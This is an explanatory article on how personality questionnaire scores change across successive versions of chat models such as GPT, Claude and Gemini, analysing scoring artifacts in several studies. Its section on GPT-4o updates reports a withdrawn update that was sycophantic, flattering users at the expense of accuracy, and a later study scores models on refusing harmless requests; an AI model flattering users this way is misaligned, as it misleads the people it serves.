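# Personality score changes across successive versions of commercial chat models

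## How chat models are updated and how their personality is scored

Chat models are programs that answer written messages in ordinary language. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. All three companies replace the models behind these products several times a year. Besides differing in ability, a new model may describe itself differently, write in another tone, or flatter its users more than the old one did. Researchers have tried to measure such differences by giving successive models personality questionnaires written for people and comparing the scores. Users have also noticed changes and sometimes complained loudly about them. The changes users notice may not affect the scores, and some changes in the scores may go unnoticed.

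### What an update changes

To make a chat model, a company first trains a base model by adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well across an enormous collection of writing. In post-training, the company trains the model further on examples of good answers, then uses reinforcement learning to strengthen the kinds of response that raters prefer. Most of a chat model's manner comes from post-training. Finally, the company puts a system prompt, a set of hidden instructions, in front of whatever the user types.

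A version is a release whose trained weights differ from those of the previous release, whether or not its public name has changed. A new system prompt therefore does not make a new version, though users may be unable to tell the difference. The two kinds of change can happen within weeks of each other. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a system prompt update on 22 January 2026 that made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. On 10 February, OpenAI announced another update to GPT-5.2 Instant, which was intended to give it a more measured tone and also reached the API, the interface through which programmers send text to a model directly. This suggests that the model itself changed, not only ChatGPT's instructions, but OpenAI does not state this in the notes.

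One public name can cover many versions of a model. OpenAI announced updates to GPT-4o in August, September and November 2024 and in January, March and April 2025. The January update made the model use emoji more freely, while early testers reported fewer emoji after the March update. OpenAI withdrew the April update within days because it was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered or agreed with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. The company admitted that it could not say exactly how the August 2024 update had changed the model's responses, because measuring such differences was still a research problem. A paper that reports "GPT-4o's personality" without a date therefore does not identify which version was tested.

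### Snapshots and aliases

Developers can keep a model fixed by using a snapshot, a version frozen under its own name, such as gpt-4-0314 or claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929. An alias looks much the same in code but points to whatever version is current. OpenAI's *Chat Latest* page describes one, chat-latest, which follows the model in ChatGPT, and OpenAI's *Changelog* records that the company repointed it on 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026. A researcher who gave chat-latest a questionnaire in September and again in December would have tested two different models without changing any code. Google has similar aliases, such as gemini-flash-latest, which it repoints with every new release after two weeks' notice by email. Google promises only that the models behind its "stable" names "usually" do not change.

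A model name without a date can be either an alias or a snapshot. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias, while claude-sonnet-4-6 is a snapshot, because the company dropped dates from its names with the 4.6 generation. Anthropic adds that the weights behind a name stay fixed, but changes to the systems around them (request routing, safety filters, the code that picks each word) occasionally shift the model's behaviour slightly. These shifts could affect any retest.

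A true retest therefore requires a snapshot. If a score obtained through an alias changes, the researcher cannot retest the earlier model to find out whether the model changed or the measurement was noisy. Snapshots are not permanent either. On its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, and at least three months' notice for specialised variants such as chat models.

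### The Big Five and its questionnaires

Most of the studies use the Big Five, the standard model of human personality, which has five broad traits: openness (curiosity, imagination), conscientiousness (order, diligence), extraversion (sociability, energy), agreeableness (kindness, trust) and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and get upset). Some questionnaires score the opposite of neuroticism and call it emotional stability, so a rise in one means a fall in the other.

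A standardised questionnaire of this sort is called an inventory, and its items are short statements that respondents rate by how far they apply. Three inventories recur in work on chat models. The Big Five Inventory (BFI), also written BFI-44, has 44 items that complete the phrase "I see myself as someone who...", rated from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). The IPIP-50 has ten items per trait and comes from the International Personality Item Pool, a free public collection. Under the instructions on the IPIP website, respondents judge themselves against people they know of the same sex and roughly the same age, a comparison that has no clear meaning for a chat model. The IPIP-NEO, the longest of the three, has 300 items and divides each trait into six narrower facets. Johnson (2014), in *Measuring thirty facets of the Five Factor Model*, cut it to 120 items, four for each facet.

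### A worked score

The agreeableness scale of the BFI has nine items. Four of them are reverse-keyed, meaning that agreement counts against the trait, so the scorer subtracts each of those answers from 6.

| "I see myself as someone who..." | Answer | Scored as |
|---|---|---|
| is helpful and unselfish with others | 5 | 5 |
| has a forgiving nature | 4 | 4 |
| is generally trusting | 4 | 4 |
| is considerate and kind to almost everyone | 5 | 5 |
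| likes to cooperate with others | 5 | 5 |
| tends to find fault with others (reverse) | 2 | 4 |
| starts quarrels with others (reverse) | 1 | 5 |
| can be cold and aloof (reverse) | 2 | 4 |
| is sometimes rude to others (reverse) | 1 | 5 |

The scored values add up to 41, and 41/9 gives a trait mean of 4.56. On a scale from 0 to 100, this is (4.56 − 1)/4 × 100 = 89. Studies convert scores differently, so their figures are hard to compare. The IPIP scoring rule produces only a sum. As a percentage of the maximum sum, the score would be 41/45, or 91, and a model that answered 3 to every item would get 60 instead of 50.

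Chat models usually choose their words with some randomness, so a second run may give different answers. If five runs give sums of 41, 39, 42, 40 and 41, their average is 40.6, which converts to 87.8 out of 100, and their standard deviation is 1.14, or about 3.2 points on the 100-point scale. If a newer version averaged 90 over five runs with the same spread, the gap of 2.2 points would be about as large as the standard error of the difference (2.0), so it would not be good evidence of a change in personality.

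### Self-report, observer rating and behavioural measure

Everything in the example is self-report, meaning the model's own description of itself. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) prints a typical prompt in full. The prompt tells the model that it is a participant in a personality research study, that it should answer each BFI item with a number from 1 to 5, and that it must not mention being an AI.

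In an observer rating, a person or another model reads the tested model's responses and scores the trait, instead of the model rating itself. The responses may be to a short story. *The Narcissus Hypothesis* (2025) reproduces one in which a housemate paints the respondent's bedroom without asking, and the model has to say how it would feel and what it would do. In *LMLPA* (2024), GPT-4 reads written answers and scores each trait on a five-point scale. Model raters may have their own biases, but some evidence supports using them. In *Beyond Self-Reports* (2025), models held conversations with a subject model and then rated it. Their ratings of openness, agreeableness and neuroticism agreed better with human readers' ratings than the subject's self-report did, though the human sample was small.

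A behavioural measure scores a trait from what the model writes or does in ordinary tasks. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) instructed models to take on a trait at a chosen strength, had them write social media posts, and checked whether the posts changed to match. To compare two versions, a researcher could send both the same everyday requests and count how many replies open with praise for the user. Such counts may not agree with self-report, since even in people, behavioural and self-report measures correlate at only about 0 to 0.20 (*Your LLM, Your Style*, 2026).

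### What can distort a score

A response style is a habit of using the answer scale in a certain way whatever the item says. The classic example is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with any statement. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate of around 10% for this effect in human surveys. Reverse-keyed items are partly meant to cancel it, but they do so fully only if a scale has equal numbers of reverse-keyed and forward-keyed items. On the IPIP-50, eight of the ten emotional stability items are reverse-keyed, so a model that simply agreed with all ten items by answering 4 would score 2.4 and appear rather unstable.

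Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, separate the habit from the trait with simple arithmetic. Let F be the mean raw answer to the forward items and R the mean raw answer to the reverse-keyed ones, before any reversal. Then

trait = 3 + (F − R)/2, and bias = (F + R)/2 − 3.

In the worked example, F is 4.6 and R is 1.5, so the trait score is 4.55 and the bias is only 0.05. A model that answers 4 to every item has a trait score of 3, the midpoint, and a bias of 1.

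The same reasoning applies to a group of respondents. F and R correlate negatively if the respondents differ mainly in the trait, because those with a high F have a low R, and positively if they differ mainly in bias. For neuroticism on the 300-item IPIP-NEO, Meyer and colleagues found a correlation of −0.82 across 20,993 people and +0.68 across 56 language models. Under their model, the share of variation due to bias is (1 + correlation)/2, which gives 9% for the people and 84% for the language models. Across all five traits, the share was 9–16% for the people and 81–90% for the language models.

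This is a serious problem for anyone who ranks models by personality, but it does not apply directly to successive versions of ChatGPT or Claude. Forty-six of the 56 models were open-weight, and many of those were small. The ten commercial models showed the pattern more weakly, though still well outside the human range, and were too few to test separately.

Another response style is avoiding the ends of the scale. *Is GPT-4 Less Politically Biased than GPT-3.5?* (2024) ran a Big Five test 100 times on each model and found that GPT-3.5 gave 29% of its answers at the two extremes and GPT-4 practically none. A model that never goes beyond "agree" or "disagree" cannot score above 75 when its answers are converted to a 0 to 100 scale. GPT-4's averages for openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness were all within a quarter of a point of 75. If the study converted its scores this way, those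 three averages probably reflect the ceiling created by avoiding extreme answers and are weak evidence about the separate traits.

A ceiling effect occurs when a score fails to rise because it is already near the top of its scale. The invented model above could still gain 11 points for agreeableness. If it had given the most agreeable answer to every item, a later version could have become far more ingratiating without scoring any higher.

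Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good. Reverse-keyed items don't correct for it, because a respondent giving flattering answers agrees with "considerate and kind" and disagrees with "rude", just as an agreeable respondent would. Meyer and colleagues' calculation therefore counts this tendency as part of the trait rather than as bias. In *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, Lin (2027) attributes part of the tendency to post-training, which rewards agreeable answers. If so, changes to post-training may alter both how favourably a model describes itself and how it behaves, and a questionnaire alone cannot separate the two.

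### What a comparison of versions must hold constant

Comparing two versions requires the same items, scoring method and prompt for both. According to the IPIP website, the order of the items and the number of answer options hardly matter for people, but chat models are more sensitive to format. Lin cites work in which trait profiles changed when researchers labelled the options with letters instead of numbers, or listed the scale backwards. *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models* (2023) varied the prompt for GPT-3.5-Turbo and found standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.4 on the five-point scale, smaller than the 0.7 to 0.9 among people but still equivalent to 7.5 to 10 points out of 100. Scores from two studies with different prompts could differ by that much even if the model had not changed. Earlier answers can also influence later ones when the model sees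 the whole list at once, so Serapio-García and colleagues presented each item separately.

Temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, must also match. Many studies set it to 0, so that the model always picks the most probable word and gives almost identical answers on repeated runs. That option is disappearing. For example, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, does not accept a custom temperature, so researchers cannot use it to repeat a test that was run on an older model at 0.

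Model versions must be compared through the same access route because the app and the API can give different answers under one model name. ChatGPT adds OpenAI's system prompt and any tone the user has selected, whereas an API user supplies the instructions. API scores may therefore not reflect a change made only to ChatGPT's system prompt.

Each version should be run the same number of times, and enough times to show how much its results vary. Lin warns against treating 1,000 outputs from a single model as 1,000 independent participants, which makes the margin of error look much too small. Repeating one prompt a hundred times can establish that two versions answer that prompt differently, but researchers have to reword the prompt to find out whether the difference persists.

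## Questionnaire scores from GPT-3 to GPT-4o

Between 2023 and 2025, several research groups each gave a single personality inventory to two or more early OpenAI models. They reported large differences. For example, GPT-4 scored lower than GPT-3.5 on openness and agreeableness and much higher on neuroticism. Much of this variation comes from how each model used the answer scale, and the neuroticism difference may be in the opposite direction.

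### The text-davinci models

*RealBehavior* (2023), a study from Fudan University, covers text-davinci-001, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 from the GPT-3 line. OpenAI post-trained the first two on example answers and added reinforcement learning from human feedback for text-davinci-003. The researchers left out gpt-3.5-turbo, the model then behind the free ChatGPT, because OpenAI kept changing it and the results might have gone out of date.

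The researchers gave each model the IPIP-NEO-120 and a 100-item set of Big Five markers, the longer form of the IPIP-50. Each prompt presented one statement and five possible answers, from "Very Inaccurate" to "Very Accurate". The researchers tested five temperatures, with four runs at each setting above zero, and used the models' most frequent answers. The average item scores, on a scale of 1 to 5, were as follows.

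| Trait | NEO-120: 001 | 002 | 003 | 100 markers: 001 | 002 | 003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 3.49 | 3.55 | 3.57 | 3.01 | 3.22 | 3.42 |
| Agreeableness | 2.66 | 2.89 | 4.20 | 3.42 | 3.51 | 4.39 |
| Conscientiousness | 2.95 | 3.25 | 4.67 | 3.21 | 3.42 | 4.73 |
| Emotional stability | 2.12 | 2.11 | 2.61 | 2.48 | 2.55 | 3.77 |
| Openness | 3.23 | 3.37 | 3.89 | 3.45 | 3.62 | 4.49 |

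Scores changed little between the first two models. Conscientiousness on the IPIP-NEO-120 then rose by 1.42, or 35 points on a 0 to 100 scale, and agreeableness rose by nearly as much. The researchers attribute the increases to reinforcement learning, since raters who reward helpful and harmless answers are rewarding something close to agreeableness and conscientiousness. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on one before-and-after comparison.

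The researchers also noticed that only text-davinci-003 chose the ends of the scale. They attributed the earlier models' low scores to neutral answers, but constant mild agreement fits better, because purely neutral answers would have given 3.0 on every trait. Under the IPIP scoring key, a model that answered "moderately accurate" to all 50 items of the short form would score 3.0 for extraversion, 3.2 for agreeableness and conscientiousness, 2.4 for emotional stability and 3.4 for openness, because the scales contain different numbers of reverse-keyed items. On the long form, text-davinci-001 scored 3.01, 3.42, 3.21, 2.48 and 3.45 on the same traits, in that order.

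The same habit would explain why text-davinci-001 scored as fairly agreeable on one inventory (3.42) and slightly disagreeable on the other (2.66), since most agreeableness items on the IPIP-NEO-120 are reverse-keyed. This explanation is inferred from averages, and the item-by-item answers could overturn it. If it is right, the first two models had hardly any measurable personality, and part of the jump at text-davinci-003 occurred because the model's answers began to depend on what the items meant.

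Part of the change does seem to have been in the content of the models' answers. For each trait, the researchers listed 35 everyday occasions, such as a party or a job interview, and asked the models to describe how they would behave. A separate classifier then judged whether each description suggested the trait. These scores also rose from version to version on all five traits, and misuse of an answer scale can't explain the rise because the descriptions didn't use one. However, the classifier was trained on examples written by gpt-3.5-turbo, so it may have learned that model's portrayal of an agreeable person.

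Both extraversion scales failed the study's reliability checks. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how well the items of a scale agree with one another, is about 0.9 for people on both scales, but for the models it was −0.07 on one and −2.64 on the other. Alphas for agreeableness and conscientiousness were 0.90 to 0.98, as high as in human data or higher. However, these figures came from three models run at five temperatures each, so they mostly reflect the gap between text-davinci-003 and the other two.

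### GPT-3.5 against GPT-4

*Is GPT-4 Less Politically Biased than GPT-3.5?* (Weber, Rutinowski et al., 2024) provides the most careful comparison of the next pair, using the dated snapshots gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 and gpt-4-0314. Each model took the IPIP-50 100 times in its default role and 100 times in each of four assigned political roles. The average scores for the default role are below.

| Trait | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Change |
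|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 84.75 | 75.08 | −9.67 |
| Conscientiousness | 81.23 | 75.03 | −6.20 |
| Agreeableness | 85.23 | 75.23 | −10.00 |
| Extraversion | 53.93 | 58.55 | +4.62 |
| Neuroticism | 46.63 | 67.33 | +20.70 |

(The paper's abstract gives 85.9 and 84.6 for GPT-3.5's openness and agreeableness, which do not match its own tables. The difference is too small to matter.)

GPT-4's three averages near 75 may be the highest it could reach while avoiding extreme answers, but only if Weber and colleagues converted the answers so that 1 counts as 0 and 5 as 100. The conversion rule is not in the paper or its appendix.

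The decimals in the appendix averages indicate that each trait score is 100 × (s − 10)/40, where s is the sum of a run's ten item scores and lies between 10 and 50. This is the same as (mean − 1)/4 expressed as a percentage. Averages over 100 runs then move in steps of 0.025, so after rounding to two decimals they must end in 0, 3, 5 or 8. All 50 averages in the appendix (five traits, two models, five roles) fit this pattern. If the score were instead the sum as a percentage of 50, the averages would move in steps of 0.02 and could never end in an odd digit, as 84.75 does.

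Under this scoring rule, a model that gave the mildly favourable answer to all ten items of a scale in all 100 runs would collect 4,000 points and score 75. GPT-4's average scores convert to 4,003 points for openness, 4,001 for conscientiousness and 4,009 for agreeableness. Since it almost never used the extreme answers, it could hardly have reached these totals without choosing the open, conscientious or agreeable side of virtually every item in every run.

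GPT-3.5 could score higher because it often chose the top of the scale. Its average item score for agreeableness was 4.41, which is possible only if at least 41% of those answers were at the top. The minimum is 39% for openness and 25% for conscientiousness. If GPT-3.5 had given the next milder answer in place of every extreme one, it could not have scored above 75 on any of the three traits either. So agreeableness could have fallen ten points even if GPT-4 chose the agreeable side of the scale at least as often as GPT-3.5 did.

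A single change in how GPT-4 used the scale is a much simpler explanation for its scores of 75 on openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness than a real decline in all three traits. Milder answers can reflect a real difference, since a person who strongly agrees with "have a soft heart" is presumably claiming to be kinder than one who moderately agrees, but here each trait would have had to fall by exactly the amount that brought it to 75. The correction that Meyer and colleagues use for agreeing with everything would not detect a change in scale use, because a model that answers 4 to every forward item and 2 to every reverse-keyed one has a bias of zero.

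GPT-4 had a strong tendency to avoid the ends of the scale, but playing a role could weaken it slightly. In the two right-wing roles, its agreeableness averaged 25.48 and 22.98. Mildly disagreeable answers to every item would give 25, so an average of 22.98 requires at least 8% of the answers to be at the bottom of the scale.

### The Political Compass

Weber and colleagues also gave both snapshots the Political Compass, an online test that places respondents between −10 and 10 on an economic axis (left to right) and a social axis (libertarian to authoritarian). GPT-3.5 averaged −6.59 on the economic axis and −6.07 on the social axis, while GPT-4 averaged −5.40 and −4.73. GPT-4's averages were 82% as far from the centre as GPT-3.5's on the economic axis and 78% as far on the social axis. The corresponding figures for openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness, measured from the midpoint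 of 50, were 72%, 80% and 72%.

The test has 62 statements and four possible answers, with no neutral option. A model that switched from "strongly agree" to "agree" throughout would move towards the centre without changing sides on any statement. The test's publisher keeps the scoring formula private, so it is impossible to calculate how far the model would move.

Others have interpreted such movement as political. PsyPost's *ChatGPT is shifting rightwards politically* describes a study in which Yifei Liu and colleagues collected 3,000 Political Compass responses from each of several GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions to look for an ideological shift. If a model starts well to the left, giving less strong answers can move its final coordinates to the right just as a change in political position would. The number of statements on which the model switched between agreeing and disagreeing would distinguish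 the two.

### Did GPT-4 become more neurotic or less?

Response style cannot explain the neuroticism result. GPT-3.5's average of 46.63 corresponds to an item score of 2.87, and GPT-4's 67.33 to 3.69. To raise the average by 0.83 merely by softening extreme answers, at least 83% of GPT-3.5's answers would have had to be at the bottom of the scale, and in that case its average could not have been above 1.68. GPT-4 must have changed sides on some items. (The rise in extraversion is smaller, and softening could account for it if GPT-3.5's strong answers were mostly on the introverted side.)

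It is unclear whether neuroticism rose or fell between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The IPIP-50 measures emotional stability, so its score must be reversed to give neuroticism, and Weber and colleagues do not mention doing this. If they used the official key and labelled the unreversed total "neuroticism", GPT-4 was 20.7 points more stable than GPT-3.5, and the study's most striking finding is backwards. The decimals can't settle the question, because the scores would end in 0, 3, 5 or 8 whether or not they were subtracted from 100. The published shares of each answer option can't settle it either, because they combine all five roles.

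A mislabelled scale seems the more likely explanation. If GPT-4 gave only mild answers, a neuroticism score of 67 means that it took the unstable side on eight or nine items out of ten, agreeing that it has frequent mood swings and gets irritated easily. This would be odd in a model that gave the flattering answer to almost all 30 items on openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness. It is possible, though, since the PID-5 results below include a GPT-4 that described itself as very anxious. The raw answers would settle the question.

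### How much the choice of test matters

An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *The Self-Perception and Political Biases of ChatGPT* (Rutinowski, Franke and colleagues, 2024), gave the 23 March 2023 version of ChatGPT-3.5 a commercial 88-item Big Five test ten times through the app. The model averaged −6.48 and −5.99 on the Political Compass, almost the same as Weber and colleagues' GPT-3.5 snapshot. Its agreeableness score was also close, at 82.55 compared with 85.23 for the snapshot.

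The two GPT-3.5 releases, only weeks apart, scored 76.3 and 84.75 on openness, a gap of 8.5 points. The gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a single test was 9.7 points. Anyone comparing GPT-3.5's openness score on the 88-item test with GPT-4's on the IPIP-50 would have concluded that openness had not changed.

### Maladaptive traits on the PID-5

The Personality Inventory for DSM-5 (PID-5) measures traits that psychiatrists associate with personality disorders. Its 220 items, rated from 0 ("very false") to 3 ("very true"), are grouped into 25 facets, such as anxiousness and deceitfulness. Each of five broad domain scores is the average of three facets. In *Mind the (AI) Gap* (2024), Hamalwa gave the PID-5 to GPT-4 and three variants of GPT-3.5: the ChatGPT app's version, the snapshot gpt-3.5-turbo-1106, and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which was built to follow single instructions. The models received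 the items in batches of ten at a temperature of 1. Hamalwa does not state how many times each model took the test, so readers cannot judge how much the scores vary between runs.

| Domain | ChatGPT-3.5 | 3.5-turbo-1106 | 3.5-turbo-instruct | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative affect | 1.82 | 1.92 | 2.41 | 2.00 | 0.92 |
| Detachment | 1.66 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| Antagonism | 1.61 | 0.74 | 1.74 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
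| Disinhibition | 1.82 | 0.69 | 1.48 | 0.98 | 0.66 |
| Psychoticism | 2.00 | 1.63 | 1.95 | 0.97 | 0.63 |

The last column averages the human norms for the same three facets. Hamalwa compares the models with published norms for whole domains, which use more items (53 for negative affect, compared with 23 for the models' score). The choice of norm determines whether GPT-4 scores above or below people on disinhibition. Its 0.98 is below the published domain norm of 1.06 but well above the human average of 0.66 on the matching facets. Hamalwa's text and tables also differ on which model scored highest or lowest. For example, the text describes gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 as the least callous, deceitful and irresponsible, but GPT-4 has the lowest scores for these traits in the tables.

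These scores may reflect a tendency to agree with items rather than a disturbed personality, though Hamalwa links ChatGPT-3.5's scores to borderline and schizotypal personality disorders. Only 16 of the inventory's 220 items are reverse-keyed, so it has almost no protection against this tendency. A model that answered "somewhat true" to every item would score 2.0 on every facet without reverse-keyed items. ChatGPT-3.5 scored exactly 2.0 on all three psychoticism facets, which together have 33 items.

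GPT-4's profile is harder to dismiss in this way. It scored 0.0 for irresponsibility and 0.1 for deceitfulness, but 2.56 for anxiousness, compared with a human average of 1.02. A model that agreed with everything could not produce that contrast, and neither could one that avoided the ends of the scale, as the March 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 had done on the IPIP-50. Hamalwa used the undated name gpt-4, so the model may have been a later version. Alternatively, the four-point scale may have encouraged firmer answers. Either way, models called GPT-4 did not always show the tendency that produced the row of 75s.

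### GPT-4o in May 2024

*Do Chatbots Exhibit Personality Traits?* (*Information*, 2025) compares ChatGPT-3.5 with ChatGPT-4o, and Google's free Gemini with its paid Gemini Advanced. On 31 May 2024, less than three weeks after GPT-4o's release, two researchers in Poland gave each chatbot the IPIP-50 ten times in English and ten times in Polish. They used the ordinary apps with default settings and opened a new chat for every run.

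The four chatbots differed significantly on every trait except openness (called Intellect/Imagination in the IPIP-50), where they all scored at or near the maximum. Because of this ceiling effect, their similar scores are not evidence that they were equally open. GPT-4o rated itself much lower in agreeableness than ChatGPT-3.5 did. The researchers took this as evidence that an update can substantially change a chatbot's personality, and predicted that newer chatbots would rate themselves progressively lower on agreeableness and extraversion.

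The score differences may also reflect the procedure. The prompt told the chatbot to answer "according to who or what you are", and after each run the researchers asked whether the answers described it. If the chatbot replied that it had answered as a typical human would, they questioned it further until it confirmed that it was answering as a chatbot. They analysed the final set of answers. ChatGPT-3.5's answers changed in one of the ten English runs and five of the ten Polish ones, but its scores did not change significantly. The scores of GPT-4o and Gemini Advanced changed considerably, with emotional stability and conscientiousness rising and extraversion and agreeableness falling.

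Software that takes the items literally would be expected to score in these directions. Three of the ten agreeableness items are "sympathize with others' feelings", "have a soft heart" and "feel others' emotions". A chatbot that gives the least agreeable answer to these three because it has no feelings, and the most agreeable answer to the other seven, scores 70 out of 100 instead of 100. Literal answers raise the emotional stability score, because eight of its ten items describe distress or moodiness. A chatbot that firmly denies all eight scores at least 4.2 out of 5, even if it also denies being relaxed. GPT-4o's low agreeableness may therefore reflect a greater readiness to describe itself as a machine rather than less warmth towards users. In the first set of answers, which the chatbots gave as a typical human, none of the four differed significantly from human norms on any trait.

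This GPT-4o also predates the sycophantic update by eleven months, so its low score does not contradict what users noticed in April 2025.

Ten runs were few given how much the answers varied. The standard deviation between runs, averaged over all the chatbots, was 0.68 on the five-point scale for both extraversion and agreeableness, equivalent to 17 points on a 0–100 scale. ChatGPT-3.5 in English varied least, with an average standard deviation of 0.16 across the five traits, and Gemini Advanced in Polish varied most, with 0.93.

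The free version of Gemini gave significantly different answers in English and Polish on every trait except conscientiousness, while Gemini Advanced showed no significant difference on any trait. The researchers suspect that newer chatbots are becoming independent of language. But Gemini Advanced's answers also varied most from run to run, and with ten runs per language, the test could easily have missed a real difference. The study also compared two products available on the same day, so it is little evidence of how Gemini changed over time.

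### Why the studies disagree about direction

Weber and colleagues found that GPT-4 was less agreeable than GPT-3.5. On the PID-5, however, GPT-4 scored lower than all three GPT-3.5 variants on antagonism, which psychologists regard as the opposite of agreeableness, so it was more agreeable by that measure.

How GPT-4 used the answer scale is enough to produce this conflict. Weber and colleagues' GPT-4 gave mild answers, which capped its agreeableness at about 75. Hamalwa's GPT-4 answered "very false" to nearly every item about deceit, which brought its antagonism down to 0.52. If it had answered "somewhat false" to those items instead, its deceitfulness would have been 1.0 rather than 0.1. That change alone would have raised its antagonism to about 0.82, above the 0.74 of gpt-3.5-turbo-1106.

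The score change can also depend on which GPT-3.5 variant is the baseline. GPT-4 scored 0.84 lower on disinhibition than ChatGPT-3.5 but 0.29 higher than gpt-3.5-turbo-1106. On negative affect, it scored slightly higher than both but 0.42 lower than gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The three GPT-3.5 variants differed from one another by up to 1.1 points on a domain, more than GPT-4 differed from the closest of them on any domain.

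Similar score drops in different studies can have different causes, so they don't necessarily show a steady decline. Weber and colleagues found lower agreeableness in GPT-4 than in GPT-3.5, and a study published in *Information* a year later reported the same result for GPT-4o. GPT-4 scored ten points lower because it answered "agree" where GPT-3.5 had answered "strongly agree", while GPT-4o's score probably fell because it answered as a machine without feelings.

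## Questionnaire scores across later GPT, Claude and Gemini models

After GPT-4o, researchers moved from comparing two versions to testing models from many companies at once. The newer studies cover dozens of models, but few are successive versions of one product. Many are larger and smaller models from the same generation, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, so differences between them don't show what an update changed. Only one of these studies reports a full set of Big Five scores for both a version and its direct successor (Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4).

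### Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4

Shirakashi (2025), in *Personality Convergence in Large Language Models*, gave the BFI-44 to eight models from six companies in June 2025. Each model took the questionnaire ten times in English at a temperature of 1, with the items in random order. Shirakashi prompted the models to respond to each statement "as if it describes you personally". The paper's 3,520 assessments are single answers (8 models × 44 items × 10 sessions), or 80 completed questionnaires.

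| Trait | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 | Change | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1 | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.34 | 4.20 | −0.14 | 3.51 | 3.63 | 3.86 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.79 | 4.18 | −0.61 | 5.00 | 4.99 | 4.79 |
| Extraversion | 4.12 | 3.79 | −0.33 | 3.15 | 2.80 | 3.47 |
| Agreeableness | 4.89 | 4.34 | −0.55 | 4.69 | 4.17 | 4.53 |
| Neuroticism | 1.69 | 2.00 | +0.31 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.25 |

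(GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 differ in size as well as generation, so they are not a version and its successor.)

Claude's conscientiousness score fell 15 points and its agreeableness score fell 14 in one update, on a 0 to 100 scale. Shirakashi tentatively suggests that Claude Sonnet 4's scores might indicate more emotional variability and less organisation. But all five trait scores moved towards the midpoint of the scale, which would also happen if Claude had simply begun giving milder answers, as GPT-4 did earlier.

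The averages fit this explanation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet must have given the most favourable answer to at least 79% of the conscientiousness items and 89% of the agreeableness items, while Claude Sonnet 4 could have reached its averages with as few as 18% and 34%. A model that answered "disagree" to every anxious item and "agree" to every calm one would score exactly 2.00 on neuroticism, as Claude Sonnet 4 did.

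Shirakashi also published how much the average answers to each trait's items differ from one another. For Claude Sonnet 4, this spread is zero for neuroticism, which constant mild answers would produce. However, it is also zero for openness, where the mean is 4.20. Each of the ten openness items would have to average exactly 4.2 over ten sessions, which is unlikely, so these figures may contain an error.

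A real change in how Claude describes itself is still possible, but Shirakashi used only one prompt and did not test whether the difference between the two Claude models was statistically significant. The changes in extraversion and neuroticism are about as large as those caused by rewording the prompt for GPT-3.5, so they might not appear with a second prompt.

### Scores near the ends of the scale

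The eight models' scores, converted to a 0 to 100 scale, averaged 95 for conscientiousness, 88 for agreeableness and 6 for neuroticism. GPT-4o-mini gave the most conscientious answer all 90 times. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash each gave the least neurotic answer all 80 times.

Shirakashi concludes that the companies' models are converging on an idealised personality and suggests several causes, including reinforcement learning, safety filtering and flattering self-descriptions in the training text. A ceiling effect may also make the models look more alike than they are.

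Later versions of some models have less room to score higher. A successor to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored 4.84 for agreeableness, could gain at most 4 points out of 100, while a successor to GPT-4.1, which scored 4.17, could gain up to 21.

Items written for chat models can have the same problem. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items about habits such as agreeing too readily, refusing harmless requests and adding unwanted detail. One resulting scale measures deference, meaning how far a model stays within the request and withholds its own judgement. All 25 models scored between 1.01 and 1.98 out of 5. If a later version became less deferential, its score could not fall much, although a version that reported deferring more would stand out.

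### From GPT-4.1 to GPT-6 Luna

In *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026) tested the longest series of models from one company. They gave 11 inventories in Russian to 22 models, including GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and a model the paper calls both "GPT-6-Luna" and "GPT-5.6-Luna", so its generation is not entirely clear. They tested no Claude or Gemini models.

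The questionnaires cover personality, aggression, attachment, anxiety and depression. Each prompt contained a whole questionnaire and told the model that it was a human and should give the first answer that came to mind. The researchers ran each questionnaire three times at each temperature, which gave nine runs for GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 and Luna had six runs because the researchers could not run them at temperature 0.

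On the 16PF, a questionnaire that measures 16 traits, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 had nearly identical profiles, with high scores on reasoning, self-sufficiency and sensitivity. Luna stood out with a score of 90.74 out of 100 for emotional stability. Its answers indicated no symptoms of depression, and its scores were comparatively low on most measures of hostility and dark personality traits.

Luna's calm profile may partly reflect social desirability bias. The Eysenck Personality Inventory includes a Lie Scale, which counts answers that look too virtuous to be honest. Eighteen of the 22 models had elevated scores on this scale, including Luna, but GPT-5.5, which had more symptoms than Luna, did not. Like Lin, Fedorinina and colleagues attribute social desirability bias to post-training.

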